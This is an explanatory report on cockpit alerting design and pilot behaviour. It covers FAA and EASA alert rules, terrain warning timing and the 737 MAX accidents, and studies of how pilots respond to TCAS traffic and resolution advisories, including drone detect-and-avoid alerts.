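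The new rule kept the colours, and manufacturers objected to the colour limits more than to anything else. Airbus wanted to use red for failure flags that need an immediate response only in some operations. The FAA refused, because pilots who saw a red flag would have to stop and work out which kind it was. The draft rule had also banned amber for advisories, but Boeing already used it for both cautions and advisories, and the manufacturers pointed out that no known accident or incident had resulted from confusing the two. The FAA relented, and designers may now use amber for both if crews can easily tell them apart in some other way. Weather radar and terrain maps may still show red and amber areas, which the FAA does not count as alerts.

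Airbus also asked for some tolerance in the requirement to remove an alert, for cases where the aircraft has lost the data that would show whether the condition is over. The FAA made no exception. It said that if an alert persists after a loss of data, the pilot should usually assume that the condition persists too.

### Where terrain warnings get their seconds

Before 1975, airliners worldwide had about eight accidents a year in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground without realising it in time. The first ground proximity warning systems cut that number dramatically, according to the FAA, but did not end such accidents. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, so they can detect terrain ahead. The FAA's guidance for them defines a caution as an alert after which the crew will normally have to correct something, and a warning as one that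 requires immediate action, again without specifying times.

The *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011), from the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, gives the times for one particular product. The computer projects two zones ahead of the aircraft, a longer one for cautions and a shorter one for warnings. Both start a quarter of a nautical mile wide and spread by three degrees on each side, or more in a turn. Their length depends on the aircraft's speed and its distance from the nearest runway.

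When terrain enters the caution zone, typically 60 seconds before the conflict, the crew hears "Caution terrain, caution terrain", which repeats every seven seconds. When it enters the warning zone, typically 30 seconds before, they hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up", and "Pull up" then repeats continuously. At 240 knots, the aircraft is about four nautical miles from the conflict at the caution and two at the warning.

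Between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, TCAS also issues its RA at about 30 seconds, but its TA comes only 15 seconds earlier. A crew alerted to terrain gets twice as long between the two stages. One likely reason is that a few hundred feet are usually enough to miss another aircraft, whereas a crew may have to climb much farther to clear a ridge.

Honeywell also changed the timing in later versions. At about 300 knots and above, the system aims to give the warning 60 seconds ahead, as early as the caution in the original design, and from a maximum of eight nautical miles away instead of four. If the caution did not also come earlier, the crew of a fast aircraft would lose the separate first stage.

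Pilots also use the interval differently after a terrain caution than after a TA. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews flying at night or in cloud to apply the escape procedure immediately after a terrain caution, as they would after a warning, without first diagnosing the problem. In daylight and clear weather, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe. After a TA, by contrast, the crew should not manoeuvre in response to the alert alone.

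A terrain caution at night therefore calls for an immediate response, as a warning does by definition, but it keeps its amber colour and lower rank. It probably differs from a TA because the hazards differ. Terrain doesn't move, so an early climb rarely makes things worse. In a traffic encounter, the other aircraft may be about to level off or climb, and a crew that manoeuvres on an early guess can fly towards it.

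### Which alert comes first

The FAA's circular puts one group of alerts, time-critical warnings, above the three ranks. Crews must act on these warnings fastest. They include RAs, warnings about terrain and wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction), and warnings that the aircraft is flying too fast. An ordinary warning usually begins with a red master light and a shared sound, which prompt the pilots to read a message that names the problem. Reading a message takes too long when the warning is time-critical, so each of these warnings needs its own voice or tone and its own display in front of each pilot. The crew then knows what is wrong without looking at anything else.

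The FAA wants the wording of such a warning to prompt an almost instinctive action. It also advises against starting a voice message with "don't", because a crew that misses the first word would hear the opposite instruction.

The circular also provides for staged alerts. A caution that often comes before a time-critical warning should have sounds and displays consistent with those of the warning. A crew that hears "Traffic, traffic" therefore knows at once what the hazard is, without having to look up a general caution.

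If several conditions arise at once, the normal order is time-critical warnings, other warnings, cautions and then advisories. The crew should normally hear only one alert at a time. An alert that has started should finish before the next begins, but a more urgent one must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. The interrupted alert may sound again if its condition still exists. On a screen, designers can list the most urgent or most recent message first within each rank.

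Regulators have worked out a more detailed order for terrain, wind-shear and traffic alerts. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013) includes a list of 23 numbered places, from which these are taken:

| Place | Alert | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind shear around the aircraft | Warning |
| 2 | "Pull up" for a high sink rate | Warning |
| 5 | "V1" callout on take-off | Advisory |
| 6 | Engine failure callout | Warning |
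| 7 | "Pull up" for terrain ahead | Warning |
| 8 | Wind shear ahead | Warning |
| 10 | "Minimums" callout on landing | Advisory |
| 11 | Terrain ahead | Caution |
| 20 | Wind shear ahead | Caution |
| No number, listed last | TCAS RA | Warning |
| No number, listed last | TCAS TA | Caution |

This order departs from the ranks in several places. The callout for V1, the speed beyond which it is normally too late to abandon a take-off, is only an advisory, but it comes before an engine failure warning and a "Pull up" for terrain ahead. The "Minimums" callout, which marks the height at which the pilots must see the runway or abandon the landing, comes before a terrain caution. EASA gives no reasons, but both callouts mark a moment when the pilots must decide, and both take about a second to speak. A late callout is useless or misleading, whereas a caution can usually wait a second.

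The FAA's terrain guidance also puts "Minimums" ahead of the terrain caution. For screens that show both terrain and wind shear, however, the FAA and EASA follow the ranks, putting both warnings ahead of both cautions. A message can stay on a screen while the pilot reads another, so a short advisory doesn't need to go ahead of a higher-ranked alert.

Terrain and wind-shear warnings silence TCAS, even though the circular classes both these warnings and RAs as time-critical. Neither authority explains why. One possible reason is that the other aircraft's crew may still prevent a collision, while only the crew on board can avoid the ground.

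Some older aircraft could not coordinate their alerting systems in this way. The FAA accepted that two alerts might sound together in those cockpits, as long as the crew could understand the words and were not confused by the visual alerts.

### When no alert should sound

A condition should not raise an alert if the crew does not need to be aware of it. The FAA accepts that pilots may not need to know about a failed sensor if other identical sensors can provide the same data, but they do need to know if the aircraft has only one. The FAA is concerned that crews may ignore a real alert after frequent false or nuisance alerts, and the same concern led it to reject the early collision avoidance systems. The circular presents this as a lesson from experience and cites no measurements.

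Other alerts can do harm if they come at the wrong time. The FAA advises designers to inhibit an alert if it could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond. During take-off, for example, a message about a minor fault might lead a pilot to brake hard at a speed where it is safer to continue, so the system can hold the message back until the aircraft is safely in the air. Designers must document tests and analyses showing that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not reduce safety.

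Inhibits also help when one failure would set off many alerts. If an engine stops, the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply it drives stop too. The circular suggests a single "umbrella" message about the engine instead of one for each. A "collector" message does the same for related alerts with different causes, such as several doors open at once. It is particularly useful when the combination needs its own procedure. For instance, losing two hydraulic systems calls for different steps from losing one, and the crew could follow the wrong checklist if they saw separate messages.

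Honeywell's terrain system stores a list of places where it adjusts the sensitivity of certain alerts. It makes them less sensitive where normal approaches used to set off nuisance alerts, and more sensitive where the older logic gave too little protection. Pilots can switch off the look-ahead alerts with a terrain inhibit switch, but the basic ground proximity alerts keep working.

When pilots inhibit an alert by hand, the FAA wants a clear indication in the cockpit for as long as the inhibit lasts. The circular's paragraph on inhibits contains no such provision for alerts that the system inhibits automatically, so a crew may have to remember which alerts are unavailable in the current phase of flight.

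If a faulty alert will not stop and its noise or flashing interferes with safe flying, the rule requires a way to suppress it. The control must be hard to operate by accident or habit, and the crew must be able to see that the alert is off. Designers may not rely on pilots to pull a circuit breaker to suppress the alert.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 both used Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. On each flight, one sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The false reading made one pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall that was not happening, and it made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit show different values. It also triggered a flight control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people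 in total.

In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB examined the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and counter it with the controls. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which cuts electrical power to the trim motor. Boeing had tested the movement in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it, so the pilots in those tests did not also have to deal with a shaking column and conflicting instruments.

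The NTSB found that neither accident crew had responded as Boeing assumed, nor had the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, though they eventually cut the power and landed safely. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert and indication a failure might produce whenever a safety assessment relies on pilots responding immediately and correctly. It also called for better ways to test such assumptions and design standards for tools that help crews diagnose a failure.

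A stricter ranking would not have helped these crews much. The stall warning rightly ranks near the top, but here it was false, and a pilot who gave it priority would have turned to the wrong problem. The movement that was endangering the aircraft had no alert. Alerts are ranked on the assumption that each one is true and points to its own condition. An umbrella message about the failed sensor would have been closer to what the crews needed, but the computer would first have had to detect the failure.

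The accidents are also not a full test of the 2010 rule. The MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that applying parts of the rule to it would be impractical.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. From the end of 2022, the FAA could no longer approve a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions and respond to system failures. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In return, it required more safety features on the MAX, including a better check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

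## Does an early first alert help?

A first alert can make pilots notice other traffic sooner, but experiments have not shown that this helps them respond faster or stay farther from the other aircraft once the second alert comes. The two main pilot experiments varied how conspicuous the first alert was, or how much information came with it. Neither tested the second alert alone, so neither measured the first alert's full value. The main drawback, which is easier to document, is that some pilots manoeuvre on the first alert when they should wait.

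### What a crew may do after a TA

After a TA, the crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare for an RA, using all the information they have. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) forbids them to manoeuvre in response to the TA alone. According to EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin *Traffic, traffic* (2012), on average only one TA in ten leads to an RA.

ICAO gives two reasons for the ban. The traffic display shows bearing too coarsely, and pilots find it hard to judge from the display how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. The display also shows everything relative to the crew's own moving aircraft, without speed vectors, so a symbol can move across the screen in a different direction from the aircraft it represents. ICAO also warns that the aircraft a pilot sees out of the window may not be the one that triggered the TA, and that pilots can misjudge an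 encounter by eye, particularly at night.

TCAS also coordinates only RAs between aircraft, not TAs, so two crews who both act on a TA can easily choose the same direction.

EUROCONTROL's guidance in the ACAS II Bulletin *ATC Matters* (2016) still allows a crew to slow a climb or descent in one situation, when the other aircraft is at the level next to the one they are cleared to. In this case, ICAO recommends a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute or less over the last 1,000 feet, whether or not there has been a TA, unless the controller has specified a rate.

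A TA can also sound when everyone is doing what the controller intended. Suppose two aircraft on steady courses will pass m nautical miles apart at a relative speed of v knots. From the formula for modified tau, its lowest value, in seconds, is

lowest modified tau = 7,200 × √(m² − DMOD²) ÷ v

At 35,000 feet the TA threshold is 48 seconds and the TA value of DMOD is 1.3 nautical miles. If two aircraft will pass 5 nautical miles apart, a common radar separation standard, the range test for a TA is met at any relative speed above about 725 knots, which is also the figure EUROCONTROL gives. The range test for an RA would need about 1,000 knots. Two airliners flying in opposite directions at 450 knots each have a relative speed of 900 knots, enough to meet the range test for a TA but not for an RA. If one of them is climbing or descending through the other's level, both crews may hear "Traffic,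 traffic" even though the controller has kept the aircraft properly separated.

### Four encounters

In the first of four incidents that EUROCONTROL describes, an Airbus A320 was climbing to 34,000 feet while a Boeing 737 descended on a parallel, opposite track. They were going to pass 5.5 nautical miles apart, half a mile more than the controller needed. He had told both crews to hold their headings and pointed out the traffic to them. About 20 seconds before the aircraft passed, the A320's crew turned right by ten degrees because of "a TCAS alert". They soon saw the 737 go by and returned to their heading. When the controller asked whether the alert had been a TA or an RA, the pilot answered, "No, it was the beginning."

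That turn had no consequences, but the second incident was more dangerous. A Boeing 767 was level at 37,000 feet when a controller mistakenly cleared an A320 on a crossing track to climb through that altitude to 38,000 feet. Both crews received a TA as the A320 passed 36,000 feet. The 767's pilot asked the controller about the traffic but got no reply, because an alert on the ground had just gone off and the controller was telling the A320 to turn right immediately. The 767's pilot saw the A320 below him on the traffic display and began to climb.

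Both aircraft then climbed at about the same rate. The 767 had reached 37,700 feet when the two crossed 2.2 nautical miles apart. The 767's pilot had climbed away from where the A320 was and towards the altitude it was cleared to, which his display didn't show. The A320's turn kept enough horizontal distance between them to prevent any RA.

The other two incidents show why a crew cannot assume that an RA will follow a TA. A Tupolev 154 descended through its cleared level of 15,000 feet towards an Airbus A319. Both crews got TAs, and the Tupolev's crew saw the A319. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to climb back to 14,000 feet, which they did after reaching 13,300. The aircraft came uncomfortably close, within 800 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, but neither crew got an RA because the horizontal distance was enough to rule out a collision.

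In the fourth encounter, an Airbus A321 was 2,000 feet above a Boeing 757 and slowly overtaking it. The controller forgot about the 757 and cleared the A321 to descend, and its descent rate reached 3,300 feet per minute. When the two were 685 feet apart vertically and one nautical mile apart horizontally, the A321's crew got an RA with no TA before it because the height difference was shrinking so fast. At that rate the A321 would have reached the 757's altitude in about 12 seconds. The first instruction was to level off, and "Climb" followed almost at once. The 757's crew did get a TA, but only a few seconds before "Descend".

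EUROCONTROL also works through two hypothetical cases in which acting on a TA creates the need for an RA. In one, two aircraft on crossing tracks both get TAs when they are 7.4 nautical miles apart. The first is climbing through 29,200 feet and the second is descending through 29,800. If both carry on, they pass through the same altitude while 5 nautical miles apart, and neither gets an RA. If the crew of the higher aircraft levels off after seeing traffic 600 feet below and climbing, both crews get RAs at 5.5 nautical miles.

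In the other case, two aircraft at the same altitude would come no closer than 5 nautical miles if neither turned, but five seconds after the TA the crew of the faster one turns right to avoid the other. The turn triggers RAs on both aircraft and reduces the closest distance to 1.7 miles. In both cases the crew responds sensibly to what the display shows at that moment, but the aircraft would have stayed safely apart without that response.

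Similar incidents continued after the 2012 bulletin. EUROCONTROL's 2016 issue describes a 737 crew who refused to continue a descent because of a TA about a 767 that was going to pass 5.9 nautical miles away. The pilot said company procedures required him to limit the descent rate after a TA. But the controller had specified a minimum rate to keep the 737 clear of other traffic ahead, so a crew that levels off to avoid one aircraft may create a conflict with another.

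A different 737 pilot told a controller that he had "TCAS traffic" ahead and was "avoiding". He had only a TA, but the controller took the words to mean an RA and stopped giving instructions, as controllers must during an RA. For a while the crew had neither an RA nor a controller to guide them. The 737 kept its heading and altitude, and the other aircraft, a military fighter that had strayed off course, passed 1.6 nautical miles away.

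Some pilots act before they get a TA. A Boeing 777 crew turned left to avoid an A319 that was still 18 nautical miles away and had triggered no alert. The turn brought them closer to it. EUROCONTROL's *Incorrect use of the TCAS traffic display* (2005) had already warned that the display tempts crews to make their own assessment and anticipate the controller. The bulletins describe instructive cases but don't measure how often pilots obey the rule, so an experiment is more useful for that.

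### What crews did in NASA's simulator

*Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) describes how NASA and the FAA tested the system on sixteen three-person airline crews in a Boeing 727 simulator before US airlines had to install it. After a day of training, each crew flew eight flights in a duty day of about ten hours, with simulated controllers, other traffic on the radio and conflicts modelled on real near-collisions. The TA came 40 seconds before closest approach, with a light and a tone instead of a voice, and the RA came 20 to 25 seconds before.

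The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each of four conditions. The first group had no TCAS. The second got the alerts but had no traffic display, so those crews couldn't tell from a TA where to look. The third had a display that normally appeared only during a conflict, and the fourth had one that was always on.

| Condition | Traffic the crew saw by eye | Rated help in spotting traffic (out of 10) | Mean response to ordinary RA (s) | Mean response to crossing RA (s) | Manoeuvres based on the display |
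|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | 52% | not asked | none | none | none |
| Alerts, no traffic display | 58% | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | none |
| Display during conflicts | 56% | 8.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Continuous display | 54% | 9.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7 |

A TA should help pilots see traffic, but in this simulator study it made no measurable difference. Crews with TCAS saw a little over half of the aircraft that triggered a TA, and crews without it saw a similar share of those that would have triggered one. Yet the crews with a display were sure that it helped. The simulator may have hidden a real benefit because its aircraft had dimmer lights than real ones, and knowing where to look doesn't help if an aircraft is too faint to see.

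TCAS may also have drawn pilots' eyes into the cockpit. One aircraft without a transponder, which TCAS could not detect, crossed the flight path near the airport at a busy moment. Three of the four crews without TCAS saw it, compared with five of the twelve with TCAS. These numbers are too small to show whether the equipment caused the difference.

The evidence on readiness is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Pilots began to respond to an RA after 1.9 seconds on average, well within the 5 seconds that TCAS allows, and only one of 57 responses took longer than 5. They rated the TA 7.7 out of 10 for preparing them to make an evasive manoeuvre. But all the TCAS crews received TAs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the TA from that of training, or of knowing that researchers were studying TCAS. It does show that crews who got only a tone and a light responded as fast, on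 average, as crews who also got a picture of the traffic.

Crews with a display took longer to begin a crossing RA, perhaps because they could see that the instruction would take them towards the traffic. The averages rest on about fifteen crossing RAs in all, so the exact figures are unreliable. The display may also have made pilots gentler on the controls. Crews without a display overshot the required vertical speed by an average peak of 2,272 feet per minute, compared with 1,221 and 1,317 for the two groups with displays.

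The clearest result is that seven of the eight crews with displays used them for evasive manoeuvres, in 14 incidents, although the researchers had thoroughly briefed all eight not to. *Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Tuttell, 1988) examines the computer records and cockpit videos of each incident. Nine were changes of altitude or vertical speed, and five were changes to a turn or heading. Ten happened during a descent, typically when the display showed another aircraft below and the crew slowed their descent or levelled off early.

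Some of these crews guessed well. One levelled off and began a slow climb, and a few seconds later got an RA to climb. Another added power to stop a descent and also got a climb RA. A third crew, with an aircraft 200 feet below them on the display, began to level off and then got an RA to descend. They obeyed and passed underneath the other aircraft, but they had used part of their warning time to start in the wrong direction.

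A fourth crew levelled off with the other aircraft four miles ahead, watched it for a while, decided it was flying the same way and chose to "sneak under" it. They never got an RA. Tuttell cites this as an example of how unauthorised manoeuvres can degrade the system, but he also describes the 14 manoeuvres as successful and says they caused only small, short departures from clearances. He wanted pilots trained to use TCAS as its designers intended, without giving up their own judgement.

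Three of the five turns were attempts to avoid aircraft that reported no altitude. The crews knew that they were breaking the rule and that they would get no RA for these aircraft. One pilot turned hard left in cloud, although his colleague thought the aircraft they were avoiding was probably in clear air below them. A ban on acting early is harder to accept when, as here, the crew cannot count on a later instruction.

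Pilots also trusted the display more than they should have. Its bearings were accurate to about 2 degrees for one group and about 8 degrees for the other, yet eleven of the twelve pilots in each group said it was accurate enough to manoeuvre on. Chappell and colleagues recommended that training stress the ban, but warned that pilots will use all the information they have to keep the flight safe.

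### A quieter first alert for drone pilots

The pilot of a large drone sits on the ground and cannot look out of the aircraft. Fern (2016) explains in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* that the traffic display therefore has to become the main source of information for judging whether another aircraft is a threat. The detect and avoid system behind the display is designed to keep the drone "well clear" of other aircraft, which means roughly more than 450 feet away vertically or 0.75 nautical miles horizontally, with an additional test based on time. This margin is much larger than the one TCAS protects.

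A US technical standard gives the system three tiers of alert above the plain symbol for nearby traffic:

| Tier | Voice alert | Condition | Rank in the standard | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | "Traffic, monitor" | Within 700 feet vertically, but on course to stay more than 450 feet away | Caution | Keep the altitude and watch |
| Corrective | "Traffic, avoid" | About 55 seconds to loss of well clear | Caution | Call the controller if there is time, then manoeuvre |
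| Warning | "Traffic, maneuver now", twice | About 25 seconds to loss of well clear | Warning | Manoeuvre first, then call the controller |

The corrective and warning alerts differ mainly in timing, and the corrective alert already permits a manoeuvre. The preventive alert instead marks an aircraft that will pass safely unless it or the pilot's own aircraft changes height, for instance when both are level and 500 feet apart. Under the standard, it is not an early version of the corrective alert for aircraft on steady courses. As with a TA, the pilot should watch and wait, and often nothing follows.

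The preventive alert requires no action, so it fits the definition of an advisory better than that of a caution. In *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, Williams, Mofle and Choi (2021), working for the FAA, tested whether downgrading it to an advisory would do harm. They randomly divided 32 experienced drone pilots into two groups of 16. One group received the alert as a caution, with a yellow symbol, a text message and the voice alert. The other received it as an advisory, in which the symbol changed from an outline to solid white, with no text or sound. Both groups saw coloured bands on the altitude scale that marked heights to avoid.

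The pilots flew two simulated missions of about 50 minutes each while searching for forest fires and photographing them. Each pilot met 18 aircraft that triggered a preventive alert. Ten of these flew past without incident. Four began to climb or descend towards the drone 10 to 15 seconds after the alert, which triggered a corrective alert. The other four did so after 20 to 25 seconds, which triggered a warning with no corrective alert in between. This last group was the hardest test of readiness because the pilot had to manoeuvre at once.

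Five pilots manoeuvred on the preventive alert itself, three who had the caution and two who had the advisory. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, which covered the remaining 27. These are the results:

| Measure | Caution | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Lost well clear | 7 of 100 encounters (7.0%) | 6 of 111 encounters (5.4%) |
| Mean severity of the loss (0 to 100) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Worst single loss (0 to 100) | 11.2 | 30.9 |
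| Reported traffic late, when it then manoeuvred | 4 of 100 (4.0%) | 27 of 111 (24.3%) |
| Reported traffic late, when it flew past | 7 of 127 (5.5%) | 47 of 136 (34.6%) |

A report counted as late if it came more than two seconds after the preventive alert. Pilots were about six times as likely to report late with the quieter advisory as with the caution, and their late reports were also more delayed. Among the late reports that the researchers reviewed from encounters where the other aircraft manoeuvred, the median delay was 11.7 seconds with the advisory and 3.8 seconds with the caution. Four pilots with the advisory each missed one aircraft completely, while no pilot with the caution missed any.

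Yet they kept well clear just as often, and they responded to warnings about as fast. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat response times as equivalent if the groups differed by less than about three seconds. The measured difference was 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a second. A likely explanation is that the next alert prompted the response. When a typical late pilot noticed the aircraft, it was only just beginning to change height, and a voice alert would soon follow whether or not the pilot had noticed it.

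The result is weaker than "no difference" may suggest. Only 13 encounters ended in a loss of well clear. If the encounters are treated as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the advisory's effect runs from 8 percentage points fewer losses to 5 points more. The researchers' test of losses showed that having the advisory was not meaningfully worse than not having it, but did not establish that the two were equivalent. Their tests of response time and severity did establish equivalence. However, those tests appear to have counted every encounter separately, although each pilot contributed several, which would make the results look more precise than they are.

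Three seconds is also a generous margin by TCAS standards, since a delay of that length after an RA reduces vertical separation by about 75 feet. The pilots had just practised until they could respond to every alert in time, and the researchers had asked them to call out all traffic, which gave them a reason to keep checking the display. In ordinary work, the pilots with the silent alert might have noticed even less. Williams and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not consider them enough on their own to lower the alert's rank.

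### When nothing follows the first alert

A first alert early enough to be useful will often prove unnecessary, and the experiments provide little evidence of how years of such alerts affect a crew. For comparison, Chappell and colleagues cite 828 hours of early airline flying with TCAS, in which crews received 473 TAs and 38 RAs, or a TA about every hour and three-quarters and an RA about every 22 hours. In their simulator, crews received an RA about once an hour and only three TAs for every RA. They found no decline in the speed or accuracy of responses over the day, but their crews had good reason to take each TA seriously. In the drone experiment, eight of every 18 first alerts escalated.

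Needless alerts can distract crews as well as lose credibility. The 727 crews rated the distraction from the alert sounds and lights at 2.2 out of 10 without a traffic display, 1.5 with one that appeared during conflicts and 4.4 with one that was always on. All three groups had the same sounds and lights, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Pilots who can already see the traffic on a display may have less use for a tone.

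More tiers also give pilots more to remember. After the drone missions, Williams and colleagues showed all 32 pilots the three symbols without sound or text. Twenty-six recognised the preventive symbol and 20 the warning, but only 17 recognised the corrective one, which differs from the preventive symbol mainly in whether the yellow circle around it is filled in. About half the pilots could not reliably tell "watch" from "avoid" by sight an hour or two after training, though the voice alerts probably made up for this in flight.

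Research outside aviation supports graded alerts more strongly. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task while they also monitored a set of numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. This graded information helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Although the monitor graded its alerts by probability and TCAS stages its alerts by time, a TA is in practice also less certain than an RA.

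*Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) compared graded and single-stage collision alerts for distracted drivers in a simulator. With graded alerts, drivers kept a larger safety margin and responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance alerts. Drivers in a second experiment also trusted the graded alerts more. A driver who gets an early alert about the car ahead can ease off the accelerator, usually at little risk, without knowing what the other driver will do next. A pilot who gets a traffic advisory has no such safe first move, so the benefit may not carry over to the cockpit.

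## Do pilots follow the second alert, and what if a controller contradicts it?

Pilots often respond to a resolution advisory (RA) late or too gently, and in about one case in ten they do nothing or go the wrong way. European radar data suggest that a little over half of crews respond roughly as TCAS assumes. If a controller's instruction contradicts the RA, the crew must follow the RA. International rules made this explicit only after a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and a collision over southern Germany in 2002. In both cases, one crew followed the controller and the other followed its RA.

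### What radar shows over Europe

When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radars on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, collected these messages for EUROCONTROL over 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. In more than nine million flight hours they found 1,256 first RAs, or about one every 7,000 hours. They excluded RAs that lasted less than eight seconds, which may not have given the crew time to respond, and messages that were corrupted or inconsistent, leaving 1,176. They could not judge whether pilots followed 144 of these, all "Monitor vertical speed" RAs, because the radar message doesn't include the vertical speeds that the crew had to avoid.

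The first edition of the study, from October 2020, used a fixed-speed test based on guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA. A crew counted as having followed the RA if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the alert. Only 38 per cent of crews passed.

This test is stricter than the response TCAS assumes. A pilot who responds exactly as assumed takes 8.1 seconds to bring a level aircraft to 1,500 feet per minute, and so fails by a tenth of a second. If the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the crew heard "Climb", the same response takes about 11 seconds.

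After experts raised this problem, the researchers added a progress test in February 2021. The current edition (2.2, February 2022) includes both tests. The progress test compares the aircraft's change in vertical speed with the change a standard pilot would have achieved by then, allowing 300 feet per minute for radar error. It also separates crews who responded weakly from those who did not respond.

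The table shows both results at eight seconds. It leaves out three "Maintain vertical speed" RAs, all of which the crews followed.

| | Climb | Descend | Level off | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of RAs | 148 | 122 | 759 | 1,029 |
| **Fixed-speed test** | | | | |
| Followed | 22% | 25% | 43% | 38% |
| Too weak | 57% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Opposite | 18% | 6% | 42% | 34% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
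| **Progress test** | | | | |
| Followed | 30% | 34% | 63% | 55% |
| Weak response | 41% | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| No response | 24% | 23% | 4% | 9% |
| Opposite | 3% | 4% | under 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The results of the two tests differ most for "Level off". The fixed-speed test classes 42 per cent of the responses as opposite, while the progress test counts only one among 759. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), writing about the first edition in *What's going on up there?*, took the high figure to mean that these crews had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

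The current edition gives a less alarming explanation. In the "Level off" cases the researchers examined, the aircraft were climbing at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average when the RA came. If an aircraft is still climbing after eight seconds, the fixed-speed test can count the response as opposite even if the pilot levels off later. Most of the cases looked like this, and in one the crew took more than 20 seconds to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski think the test may overcount opposite responses, but they want data recorded on board aircraft to confirm it.

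### What changes after 12 seconds

The researchers repeated the fixed-speed test 12 seconds into each RA that lasted that long. The share that crews had followed rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from "Level off" RAs, where the share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. It rose from 25 to 31 per cent for "Descend" and fell from 22 to 21 per cent for "Climb". Many climb and descend RAs had ended by then, so "Level off" RAs made up a larger share of the sample, but this accounts for only about two of the 17 points.

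The progress test shows no improvement, with 55 per cent passing at eight seconds and 54 per cent at twelve. The test already counted crews who were on their way to the required speed. After a climb or descend RA, about 78 per cent of the crews whose RA was still active were in the same category at both times, and crews that had started too gently rarely caught up.

Crews in level flight complied least. Of the 38 that received a climb or descend RA, only two followed it fully, and 24 did not respond at all. Some may have expected the other aircraft to level off at its own cleared altitude, as most do, but radar data can't show what they were thinking. On the progress test, 59 per cent of airline crews followed the RA, compared with 40 per cent of business jet crews.

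The radar adds uncertainty to all these figures. The ground system updates every four seconds, so an RA may be up to four seconds old when the researchers start counting. This makes crews look faster, because they had more time than the tests assume. But the radar software also smooths its estimates of vertical speed and can lag behind a real manoeuvre, which makes crews look slower.

A poor response to a climb or descend RA also seems to reduce separation. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters with only one RA in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The seven crews who followed a climb or descend RA averaged about 460 feet of vertical separation. The 26 who did not respond averaged about 280 feet, and one had only 24 feet. These samples are small, and the circumstances differed in other ways.

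The later RAs in an encounter are sometimes the most urgent. In 29 cases, the second RA told the crew to climb or descend, to do so faster, or to reverse direction. By the fixed-speed test at eight seconds, crews followed nine of these, responded too weakly to 14, went the wrong way on four and responded too strongly to two. A pilot who has barely responded to the first RA must change vertical speed more to follow a stronger one.

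### Why other studies give other figures

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) cites earlier estimates of non-compliance ranging from 1 to 35 per cent. IATA searched databases for key words and found rates of about 4 per cent worldwide and 1 per cent in Europe, but that method misses any ignored RA that nobody described as ignored. Data collected in 2011 put the European en-route figure at about 35 per cent. Pilots flew the wrong vertical speed in 21 per cent of cases, did not react in 11 per cent and flew in the opposite direction in 3 per cent.

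EUROCONTROL then surveyed pilots anonymously online, and 3,800 responded. Of these, 1,321 had received an RA in the past five years and reported how many they had received. Among that group, 194 recalled at least one RA that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. From their answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews had not followed about 229 of 2,048 RAs, or 11 per cent.

That figure is close to the 10 per cent of crews in the radar study who did not respond or went the wrong way on the progress test. The survey and radar results may therefore differ mainly in how they count weak responses, which made up nearly a third of the total. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may well remember following the RA. Pilots may also have been reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously.

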